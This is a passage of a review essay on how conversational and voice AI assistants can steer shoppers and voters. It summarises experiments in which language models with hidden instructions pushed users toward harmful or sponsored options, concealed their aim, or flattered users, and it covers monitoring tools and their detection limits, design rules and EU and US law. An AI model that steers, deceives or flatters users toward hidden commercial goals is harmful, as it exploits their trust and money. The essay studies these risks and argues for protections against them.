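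Before she confirms, she needs to know who is involved, what they will receive and what it might cost. The assistant can tell her in about eight seconds: "I can book this through TableCo, which will get your name and phone number; there's a ten-dollar charge if you cancel." "Shall I book it?" is quicker and sounds friendlier, but she could agree without learning any of this.

Naming the partner may not be enough to make people realize who is asking for their data. In the survey by Zhang, Vardhan and colleagues, most people thought Amazon was asking for their data even though the permission screens referred to "this skill". A longtime Alexa user may likewise hear "TableCo" as the name of an Alexa feature. An experiment could test this by having an assistant make the same booking in its usual voice or in a separate voice for the partner, with or without the partner's name. Participants would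 decide whether to give a phone number, then say which companies had received it. If the usual voice led more people to share their number and fewer to name the partner, that would be direct evidence that they had extended their trust in the assistant to a company they had not noticed.

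## What conversational language models add

A large language model composes each reply from the conversation so far, plus whatever instructions and saved information the company supplies. When Alexa+ offers to book a table through a partner, for example, Amazon's software can write both the offer and a new response if the customer says no. The developers of a skill with a fixed script write every reply in advance, so a customer who refuses twice has probably heard everything they prepared. Most experiments on how well language models steer people have used typed chat, and only a few have used speech.

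### From fixed lines to generated arguments

Suppose the assistant offers the woman with the coffee pods a monthly subscription. A script would give every customer the same sentence about saving a dollar a box. A language model can bring up her sister, who drinks decaf and is coming on Friday, because the woman mentioned her on Tuesday. It can also respond to objections that nobody at Amazon anticipated. If she says she doesn't want another monthly payment, it can propose a delivery every two months. If she says the cupboard is full, it can suggest a smaller box.

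Werner, Soraperra and colleagues (2024), in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*, compare conversations with AI assistants to search advertising and product rankings. An advertiser can choose keywords and a shop can reorder a list, but neither can ask a shopper why she is hesitating and then answer her objection. In their invented example, a shopper asks for a leather bag. The assistant recommends a slightly more expensive fabric one, asks whether she carries a laptop, and then tries to sell her a matching sleeve. She declines, but the assistant keeps bringing it up until she gives in.

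A good salesperson does much of this too, and the question about the laptop might save someone from buying a bag that is too small. Such a question becomes manipulative when it seems to be about the shopper's needs but is meant to find out how to overcome her refusal.

### Where the steering comes from

A one-sided reply can come from the company's instructions, the model's training or a mistake. The user can't tell which, because the reply sounds the same in each case.

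The company that runs an assistant can put instructions in a system message, which the model receives before the conversation starts and users normally don't see. A single instruction to favour the company's own brand could affect millions of conversations. But the instruction is a written record, so a court could order the company to hand it over.

Training can teach a model to steer people without anyone writing an instruction to do so. Developers commonly adjust models using people's ratings of replies. If people give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, the model can become sycophantic, meaning that it tends to flatter users and endorse what they say. A company that rewarded longer conversations or more purchases could likewise train a model to use whatever wording produces them, even though no employee chose that wording. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues,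 2026) mentions that OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had begun to validate users' harmful or delusional statements.

A conversational model can make plain errors, such as inventing a discount or making a wrong claim about a rival product. Werner and colleagues point out that a model may also steer people towards certain products without anyone intending it, if its training text mentions them unusually often. To an outside observer, this would look the same as a hidden instruction to promote those products.

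### Assistants with hidden objectives

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of giving AI assistants hidden instructions. The 233 participants typed to assistants built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some dealt with purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), and others with personal problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. In the shopping scenarios, the harmful options were a probable scam, a product over budget, and a cheap product whose subscription fees eventually pushed the total cost over budget.

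Participants rated the four options, exchanged messages with one of three assistants for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The first assistant had instructions to help the user. The second had instructions to push a particular harmful option, earning 100 points for success, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the good one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency. All three received a summary of the participant's personality.

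| Assistant | Shopping: switched to a harmful option | Shopping: switched to the best option | Personal: switched to a harmful option | Personal: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different shopping figures, 62.3% for the assistant with the hidden objective and 35.8% for the neutral one. The figures in the table are probably correct, because they match the published effect size (Cohen's h = 0.68). The gap is large in both sets of figures.

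Giving the assistant a list of tactics did not increase the rate of harmful switches. A company could therefore build such an assistant without a psychologist, by giving a goal to a model that will pursue it. The tactics may even have made people warier. In the shopping scenarios, 28.9% of participants who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive in their comments, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden objective and none of those with the neutral assistant. Sabour and colleagues had not asked about motives, so others may have been suspicious without saying so. Most participants still called the manipulative assistants helpful.

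The problems in the experiment were hypothetical and belonged to someone else, and the products had no brand names. A person spending her own money on a fitness tracker could look up reviews and would find that the scam product didn't exist. The experiment shows how readily people defer to an assistant when they have little other information, as is also the case when they shop by voice.

### Steering people towards a product

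Werner and colleagues used a milder instruction and a choice with no wrong answer. In January 2024, 528 people in Britain chatted by text with a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two novels by Haruki Murakami, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and then said which one they would buy. The researchers gave the assistant hidden instructions to play up one of the novels, chosen at random, and play down its weaknesses, without lying.

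About 36% of participants would have chosen the other book if the assistant had favoured it instead. That figure compares steering towards one book with steering towards the other. If the pull was equally strong in both directions, steering moved half as many participants, about 18%, away from the book they would have picked with a neutral assistant.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite this experiment because noticing the steering did not cancel it. Participants were asked, with a £2 bonus at stake, whether the assistant had tried to influence them, and 61% said yes. Of these, 96.3% also correctly named the book it favoured, so few can have been guessing. They were still significantly more likely to choose that book. The effect looked somewhat stronger among people who had noticed nothing, but the difference could be chance (p = .09).

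Following a recommendation after noticing the bias may be reasonable. The assistant had instructions to tell the truth, and someone who learns that a novel is a love story may want it regardless of who told them. It is more surprising that 39% missed the steering even after reading in their instructions that the assistant acted for a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell some books over others.

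Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, made the choice more realistic. They had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose a book to receive from a catalogue of real Kindle titles. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. One group used an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top. The others typed to one of five recent language models, which showed its suggestions in a swipeable row.

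| How the software promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model instructed to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

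Random picking would have given 20%. The detection score averages, across people, the share of the books each person named as promoted that really were sponsored, counting anyone who reported no bias as zero. It therefore slightly understates how many people suspected something, since 22.3% reported bias when the model persuaded freely and 14.6% when it hid its aim.

Neither chat by itself nor putting sponsored books first made much difference. Nearly all of the effect came from what the model wrote about the sponsored books. The labels and the warning reduced the effect by less than six points, which could be due to chance. The stealthy model sold a third fewer of the imaginary sponsor's books than the open one. Results were similar across the five models, which came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and two Chinese developers.

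Participants could then swap their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models created real conviction. It could equally mean that participants cared little about their choice, since most people in every group preferred a dollar to the book they had just picked, and weak preferences are easy to redirect. After participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive model, which is roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

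Results vary widely with the task. When Poonsiriwong and colleagues added a scripted, biased comparison of two named brands to typed conversations, only 29.3% of participants followed the advice, perhaps because seeing both names side by side made the bias easier to examine.

### Steering without an instruction

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* contains the clearest demonstration of how training can make a chatbot persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model, a program that scores possible replies, on more than 56,000 typed conversations to predict how far each reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the persuasive effect of open-source models by 2.32 percentage points, and a small model that could run on a laptop became about as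 persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

Nobody told the software which arguments to prefer. A retailer could use the same procedure to influence purchases instead of opinions, and its staff might never learn why the most successful replies worked. In the study, the procedure also had the side effect of lowering the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points.

The evidence on flattery is thinner. In the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use manipulative tactics. They flagged the sycophantic replies only 4.0% of the time and followed the advice 77.0% of the time, more than for any other tactic. But no group received the same advice without the flattery, so people may have followed it just because they liked the advice. People also follow advice without flattery. The same paper cites a trial of 6,474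 people in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after one twenty-minute conversation.

Error is the most likely explanation for some of what the neutral assistant did in the experiment by Sabour and colleagues. In the shopping scenarios, participants who used it switched to a harmful option almost as often as to the best one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that the model had biases of its own. Some participants may also have changed their minds at random, and because the experiment had no group without an assistant, the effect of the model's biases can't be separated from random switching.

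Ordinary assistants may cost shoppers money as well. ProMarket describes an experiment in which 265 people received 15 euros to buy clothing on Amazon and could keep what they didn't spend. Those who took advice from conversational AI tended to spend more without getting better products. One of the three assistants had instructions to push expensive items, but the other two were ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

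### The political studies of December 2025

Two large studies of political persuasion by text appeared on the same day in December 2025, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. For the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had voters in the United States, Canada and Poland chat with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. According to Petrova (2025), in *AI can change political opinions*, the conversations lasted about six minutes and shifted Americans' views by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. The effects were larger than those typical of video advertisements, according to the abstract, which Rand (2025) posted in *AI political persuasion papers in Nature+Science*.

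The four-point shift is far smaller than those on the simulated Alexa, where support for the favoured candidate rose by tens of percentage points. The scales differ, but the main reason for the gap is surely that Americans in 2024 already had opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and almost none about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, so the study provides little evidence about unnoticed influence.

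The *Science* study, by Hackenburg and colleagues, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than a 200-word message by the same model, a 41% larger effect. With the later GPT-4.5, conversation's advantage over the message was 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

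Models were most persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence. They moved people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories helped less, and appealing to the listener's moral values did worse than using no particular strategy. Persuasion rose by about 0.3 points with each additional checkable claim.

When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, but only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. This is probably because a model that has to produce many facts quickly runs out of true ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. In the *Nature* study, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims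 in all three countries, so errors can favour one side even when nobody intends them to.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tests models instructed to get people to sign real British petitions without revealing that aim. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) finds chatbots more persuasive than campaign videos. In its first study, though, the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and the typed conversations up to 500 seconds, so the chatbots had much more time to persuade people.

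### How much the personal touch matters

Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to the individual, the most feared feature of conversational AI, made models only slightly more persuasive. They gave models a participant's initial opinion and the reasons behind it, and trained some models on details such as age, gender and political party. On average, tailoring increased persuasion by 0.43 percentage points, and no method increased it by more than one.

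That result is reassuring about politics but probably applies less to shopping. Someone's age reveals little about which argument on immigration will persuade her, but it would help a seller a good deal to know that she has bought the same pods for two years, runs out every third week and once complained about the price. A home assistant collects this kind of record, while these models worked from a short profile. A higher rate of acceptance wouldn't by itself be evidence of manipulation, though, because a suggestion that suits the customer is often good service.

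A chatbot's apparent personality also seems to influence people less than they might expect. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people chat by text for three minutes with one of eight versions of a chatbot raising money for an invented wildlife charity. Each version was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Participants then decided how much of a virtual 10 euros to donate.

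Donations did not differ significantly between the eight chatbot versions (p = .07). People gave slightly more to the pessimistic ones, at the edge of significance (p = .05), though they trusted them less and felt worse afterwards. If this effect is real, it complicates using satisfaction scores to check that an assistant treats people well. Authoritative wording made no detectable difference, unlike the authoritative voice in the Mandarin experiment. But in a separate check, only 59% of people could tell the authoritative chatbots from the submissive ones, so the wording may have been too weak.

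### Tests with live speech

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on a model that could speak and listen directly, includes an early test of persuasion by a voice model. OpenAI surveyed more than 3,800 people, all in US states without a close Senate race, about hypothetical party preferences. Some listened to a recording of a human or the model, and others talked aloud with one of them.

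The model's clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations shifted opinion 65% as much as human conversations. A week later, the effects were close to zero (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips). OpenAI rated the persuasion risk as low for the model's voice and just inside medium for its text. But it measured the two in different ways, so the ratings don't show that the same words are less persuasive when spoken.

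This effect faded, whereas more than a third of GPT-4o's effect in typed conversations lasted a month. Speech might have a less lasting effect than text, but the topics also differed. People may drop a preference between parties in a hypothetical race more easily than an opinion on a policy they have argued about for nine minutes.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) includes a more recent test. A language model tried to change the minds of 24 people, who could speak to it and heard its replies through speech synthesis. It persuaded them significantly more than a control conversation did (p = .002). The result is fragile because the published group sizes appear to leave only nine people in the control group. Participants could also reread the conversation in a live transcript, which people talking to a smart speaker cannot do.

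The much larger telephone experiment in *The Sound of Persuasion* isolates the effect of voice better, because the male and female AI callers worked from the same instructions. Female voices were less persuasive when they argued for positions that clash with stereotypes about women, while male voices showed no similar drop. The sound of a live AI voice can therefore change how persuasive an argument is, at least for some combinations of speaker and topic.

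Voice models have changed considerably since 2024. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live* describes a model that can listen while it talks, says "mhmm" to show attention, and passes harder questions to a stronger model in the background. Since September 2026, outside developers have been able to build it into their own products, with more control over how it speaks and acts, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). A shop can therefore use a system message to tell the model to persuade customers, and the model will do so in a voice that sounds as though it is listening.

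The safety report for this model, OpenAI's *GPT-Live*, covers a related risk, emotional reliance on the assistant. On difficult prompts drawn from real use, the score fell from 0.88 for the previous voice model to 0.82, where higher is safer, but the change was not statistically significant. On invented test prompts, it rose from 0.72 to 0.91. The eight categories in the invented set include self-harm, hate and personal data, but not persuasion. Researchers have started to address this omission in work such as *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which contrasts persuasion with sycophancy in spoken conversations.

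### How far the typed results apply to speech

The political results would probably be weaker in speech. They depend on a large number of facts, and listeners struggle to keep track of even a few product details. An assistant speaking at 150 words a minute would need more than three minutes to make 25 claims of 20 words each, without pausing for the other person. Few people would listen to a kitchen speaker for that long. But listeners can't reread a doubtful figure or click on its source, so the false claims they do hear may be more likely to go unchallenged.

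The shopping results seem more likely to carry over to voice assistants, and speech could strengthen the effects. Readers in the e-book experiment could see rival titles next to the sponsored ones, and putting a sponsored book first barely helped it. In the Zurich battery experiment, where people heard the options, 60% took the first offer. An assistant that both chooses the first offer and argues for it would combine two influences that the typed experiment kept largely separate. Listeners would also have to rely on the assistant's description alone, much like the participants who chose among unbranded fitness trackers.

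Speech can also make people more resistant to persuasion. In the experiments described earlier, listeners were warier than readers of one request for their data, and the effort of following a spoken pitch was associated with greater awareness that it was a pitch. Both experiments used scripted voices that people may have found stilted. A model that pauses, responds to interruptions and murmurs agreement might arouse less suspicion, or more if people find it uncanny. The 2024 audio tests can't show which is more likely because they predate such models.

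Repeated suggestions may also be harder to refuse in speech than in text. Someone typing can scroll past a third suggestion, but someone speaking has to listen to it and then refuse again or cut the assistant off, and people find it hard to be curt with something that sounds polite. This is a guess based on how people treat talking machines, since none of these experiments compared repeated refusals in speech and text.

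The biggest difference may be the length of the conversation. Participants in the *Science* study needed only two turns to earn their fee but stayed for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation engaging. But they had signed up for a survey, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would have such demanding political discussions with a chatbot in ordinary life. A request for coffee pods takes only ten seconds, but an assistant that remembers past conversations can spread its persuasion over several of them. It can mention the subscription on Monday, drop it when the woman says the cupboard is full, and bring it up again three weeks later, when it calculates that the cupboard is empty.

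## Warnings, design rules and laws that protect users

A user who hears a voice assistant mention the same coffee subscription for the third time may begin to suspect that it is steering her. Researchers have started testing software that monitors conversations and points out manipulation as it happens, so that users suspect it sooner. Design rules and laws can protect users even if they never become suspicious.

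### A watchdog beside the chat

AI Watchdog, which Poonsiriwong and colleagues built and tested in 2026, shows a cartoon dog next to a typed conversation with a chatbot. A separate language model checks each reply for five tactics: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human experiences, slipping in topics the user didn't raise, and harmful advice. When it finds one, the dog barks, and a message names the suspected tactic and prompts the user to think about it.

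The test used the trip-planning and presentation tasks described earlier, with 150 people in five groups of 30. One group had no help. Two groups read a briefing about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also wrote an example of a manipulative message. The other two groups received live warnings. One could dismiss the warnings with a click, while the other had to answer them in writing.

| Help | Followed the steered suggestions |
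|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning, dismissable | 53.7% |
| Live warning, written answer required | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically significant difference (p = .004 after correction for multiple tests). In one task, the chatbot promoted a Paris hotel that had lower ratings and a higher price than its neighbour. Half of the people without help chose it, compared with 13% of those who saw dismissable warnings. Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the warning that required a written answer to work best. The two warning groups did not differ significantly, though, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring an answer weakens a warning.

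The software also gave frequent warnings. For each person in the dismissable group, it missed about 1.3 of the 10 scripted manipulations and flagged about 4.1 other replies. Warnings therefore appeared on roughly 13 of 28 replies, and nearly a third of them were false alarms, judged by the script. People who see that many warnings may start refusing suggestions in general. The 53.7% figure covers only the steered suggestions, so it doesn't measure whether people also turned down good ones.

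### Revealing the tactic and the aim

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a more explicit interface with 488 Americans. Each person typed 7 to 10 messages to a chatbot instructed to steer them towards a harmful aim without revealing it. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might nudge them towards high-risk decisions.

After the third reply, the DISARM interface showed 238 of the participants a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. A tag under each manipulative reply gave the type of pressure (emotional, cognitive or social). Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the name of the tactic, how it might affect the user, and the hidden aim it could serve.

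Participants rated a belief related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on average, and those with it moved 3.3 points:

(15.3 − 3.3) / 15.3 = 78% less movement

This effect is large, but DISARM had an advantage that no real product would have. The chatbot had to write down its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface simply displayed that plan. A company that manipulates its customers is unlikely to provide such a plan.

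Smith and colleagues also tested whether a language model could identify the tactics from the text alone. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the model scored between 0.01 and 0.11 against two human annotators, who scored only 0.35 to 0.49 against each other. A program that learns from people's judgments will also perform poorly if those people can't agree on which sentences are manipulative.

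Some of the 78% may also reflect what people were willing to report. Someone who has just learned that a chatbot was trying to mislead her may not want to admit that it changed her mind.

### Whether noticing is enough

AI Watchdog reduced compliance without making people report more manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative replies, and the groups gave similar ratings of the amount of manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate outcomes. The flags are weak evidence for this, because people who have just seen the dog bark at a message have little reason to flag it too. The ratings are better evidence, although groups of 30 are too small to rule out modest differences.

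People can also notice steering and still be influenced by it, as in the experiment on novels described earlier. In the experiment on e-books, "Sponsored" labels made little difference. DISARM probably did better because it told people the chatbot's goal and why that could harm them, whereas a "Sponsored" label shows only that somebody paid to promote a book, which may still be good.

Even with DISARM, people went along with the chatbot without pushback in 40.5% of their messages and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. Smith and colleagues worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people but also reassures them that it is safe to continue. They suggest offering a way out, such as a different chatbot or a source that isn't AI.

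### Warnings by ear

Neither study tested speech. A tag beside the text on a screen takes almost no time to read, but a spoken warning interrupts the conversation. At 150 words a minute, a 15-word warning lasts six seconds, so 13 of them would add more than a minute.

The timing of a warning also matters. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people were more likely to disregard warnings that interrupted a task than warnings that came at a quieter moment. In a spoken order, a good moment might be after the customer has heard the offer, just before the assistant asks the final "Shall I buy it?"

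A vibration might work better than a warning in words. The same paper describes Factually, a wearable fact-checker that signals doubtful claims by touch. In a controlled evaluation, this kind of monitoring helped people tell true claims from false ones without measurably increasing their mental effort. But when the monitor made mistakes, it could steer people away from accurate information. A watch could vibrate during a doubtful offer, with an explanation saved on the phone for later. The vibration would also be harder for a dishonest skill to imitate than a sound from the speaker.

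The assistant's maker could run the monitor, since it already has a microphone in the room, but it has little reason to warn people about its own sales pitches. An independent monitor would also have to listen to the conversation, and in a kitchen it would hear everyone else too. Poonsiriwong and colleagues argue that the monitor should run on the user's own device, partly because a company that collected the data could learn who is easiest to steer. Their prototype did not yet run on the user's device.

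Researchers could test whether warnings work for spoken offers by making the same offers with no warning, a one-sentence spoken warning or a vibration. Some of the offers should be honest, so that the researchers can count how many honest offers people refuse.

### Design rules

A design rule can remove the influence so that users don't have to resist it. Each rule below addresses a steering method described earlier.

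| Rule | What it blocks | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| Same voice, pace and volume for every option | Making one option easier to hear or more appealing | The effect of altered voices, but not the rule as a protection |
| A spoken label for paid results | Presenting an advertisement as a neutral recommendation | On-screen labels, which had little effect |
| Naming the company that is speaking | Extending trust in the assistant to an unknown company | Which spoken notices people prefer, but not whether they prevent the mistake |
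| Cancelling through the same channel as joining | Delay and extra effort that keep people paying | Opinions of recorded exchanges, but not actual cancellations |
| A saved transcript | Leaving the user with no way to check what she heard | None of the experiments described here |

The first rule needs a definition, because natural speech is never perfectly even. A sentence usually gets quieter towards the end. An auditor could measure the average amplitude (the strength of the sound wave) of each option and calculate the difference in decibels:

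difference = 20 × log₁₀(amplitude of option A / amplitude of option B)

If an assistant says "cancel" at half the amplitude of "keep", "cancel" is about 6 decibels quieter. A rule could limit the gap to 2 decibels, for instance, and set a similar limit for differences in pace. It should apply only to the options in a choice, since stressing an important word elsewhere can help the listener. The rule can't make two spoken options fully equal, because one has to come first, but designers could randomize the order.

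A voice assistant should say that a result is paid before it names the product, so the listener knows from the start that it's an advertisement. Labels alone did little on a screen, so a stronger rule would require the assistant to add the best unpaid result: "This one is sponsored. The top unpaid result costs a dollar less." The second sentence gives the shopper an alternative, but it also makes the reply longer, so researchers would need to check that people still listen to the end.

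Telling users the name of an outside company is most useful right before a request for information or money. A separate voice would help only if the assistant's maker controlled which voices skills could use.

Letting users cancel a paid service by voice is the easiest rule to justify, since the company already lets them sign up that way. The company can confirm the cancellation by email in case someone else in the house made the request.

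A transcript would let the woman with the coffee pods check the price she heard or show a regulator what the assistant promised. But it wouldn't record volume, pace or tone, so the company would also have to keep the assistant's audio or the settings that produced it. It could do this without storing any more of the customer's voice.

### A quiet "cancel" as a test case

Suppose the woman asks to end her $18-a-month coffee subscription. The assistant replies, "You can keep your discount, or cancel," and says "cancel" much more quietly. She misses the word, says "OK", and pays for another month. Owens and colleagues included a similar exchange in their survey.

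The laws below come from different places, so they would not all apply to the same customer.

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Would it cover the quiet "cancel"? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | Probably not, because the harm is small |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Probably not, because of its limited scope |
| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force | Probably, with proof of the likely effect |
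| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed on 11 November 2026 | Probably, if it passes in its current form |
| US FTC Act and subscription law | In force | Possibly |
| UK Media Act 2024 | Law since May 2024; radio duties apply only to assistants the government designates | No |

### The EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned certain kinds of manipulation by AI systems. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A regulator would have to prove four things to apply the ban to the quiet "cancel".

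- **A banned technique.** The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not binding, include spoken messages too quiet to notice consciously among their examples of subliminal techniques. But that example concerns a hidden message that influences the listener, whereas here she misses an option. "Purposefully manipulative" fits better if the company lowered the volume to keep people from cancelling.
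- **Distorted behaviour.** The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision. Hiding one of two options could do that.
- **A different decision.** It must cause her to decide something she would not have decided otherwise. She had just asked to cancel, so this is fairly easy to argue.
- **Significant harm.** It must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. One month's coffee is not enough.

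The last condition, significant harm, is the main obstacle to applying the ban. It isn't clear that many small losses add up to significant harm under the Act, even though Article 5 also covers harm to groups and a company that kept a million people subscribed for an extra month would take in $18 million. The ban seems better suited to an assistant that talks someone into a ruinous investment.

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, even if no significant harm results. It has applied to platforms generally since February 2024. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the ban covers only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection.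 An assistant that sells its maker's own subscription may not be a platform. Even if it is, a trick that keeps a customer paying is a commercial practice, so a regulator would have to use consumer law instead.

### EU consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the law that best fits this problem. It covers what traders do before, during and after a sale. Its general ban applies if a practice falls short of professional diligence, meaning the care and honesty that people can reasonably expect from a trader, and also distorts consumers' economic behaviour or is likely to. De Conca (2023), in *The present looks nothing like the Jetsons*, presents these conditions as alternatives, but the directive requires both.

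The distortion must lead, or be likely to lead, the average consumer to make a "transactional decision" that they would not otherwise have made. These decisions include keeping a product or using a contractual right, so staying subscribed counts. The regulator doesn't have to show significant harm.

The company could still argue that the average consumer would have asked the assistant to repeat itself. The EU's highest court describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. De Conca argues that speech can weaken even an average consumer's judgment, because spoken words disappear, arrive in a fixed order and come with little context. Under the Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive, vulnerability can also depend on the situation. Someone listening over a running tap might therefore count as vulnerable, even if she would notice the same trick on a website.

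Professional diligence is also vague. De Conca points out that ethical design principles have not yet become official industry standards. The Dutch consumer authority's 2023 guidelines mention voice assistants only once, to remind traders that the rules apply to these assistants too.

Regulators can also use the directive to argue against sending people to a website to cancel. When authorities assess whether a practice is aggressive, they consider whether the trader has put up onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract. Having to go through several menus and create a new password might count as such a barrier, though a one-minute detour may not.

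### The planned Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposes replacing the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every EU country. The European Parliament and the member states must still approve it, according to Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers*. It would then apply 12 months after entering into force, so it does not protect customers yet.

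Article 10 would ban traders from running online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this wording closely follows the Digital Services Act but covers every trader with an online interface. The proposal also lists deceptive designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add others without a new law, such as speaking the option to refuse more quietly than the option to accept. A breach of the digital fairness rules would automatically count as unfair, so regulators would not have to argue about professional diligence. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

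Whether Article 10 covers speech depends on what counts as an online interface. The Digital Services Act defines the term as any software, including websites and apps, which is broad enough to include voice assistants. If the new law uses the same definition, Article 10 should cover voice assistants even when they have no screen.

The proposal could also affect suggestions that keep people talking. De Conca asked whether speaking to an assistant more often counts as a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, report that continuing to use a service does count under the draft. A regulator could therefore challenge "by the way" prompts even if they sell nothing, but it would still have to show that they manipulate people. The draft also bans conduct that undermines compliance with the digital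 fairness rules, including through interface design.

The Commission estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in consumer losses, including lost time. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves users with too much responsibility. She advises European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules. Sibony and colleagues say it remains to be considered whether the proposal protects consumers enough when AI agents act for them.

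### The United States and the Amazon Prime case

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small loss to many people can be substantial. The quiet "cancel" could meet the substantial injury condition even though it would probably fail the AI Act's test. Saying the word more quietly also has no obvious benefit. The dispute would be over whether the woman could reasonably have avoided the charge by listening again.

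The FTC could instead argue that the reply was deceptive, meaning that it was likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that mattered to her decision. A separate law on online subscriptions, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010, requires companies to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges. If customers regularly miss the word that ends the subscription, the company will have trouble arguing that its cancellation method is simple.

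The FTC relied on both laws when it sued Amazon in June 2023. It alleged that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel, with a process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options that staff called "Iliad". Amazon settled in September 2025, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, and to let customers cancel the same way they had joined.

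If joining through an Echo counts as a separate sign-up method, Amazon can no longer send those customers to a website to cancel, as it did in 2022. The settlement binds only Amazon, though. The FTC had also written a "click to cancel" rule for all companies, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 because of how the FTC had adopted it.

FTC orders already commonly require spoken disclosures to have a volume, speed and cadence that ordinary consumers can easily hear and understand. Applying the same standard to the choices in a spoken menu would largely ban voice assistants from saying "cancel" too quietly.

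### Britain's rules for radio on voice assistants

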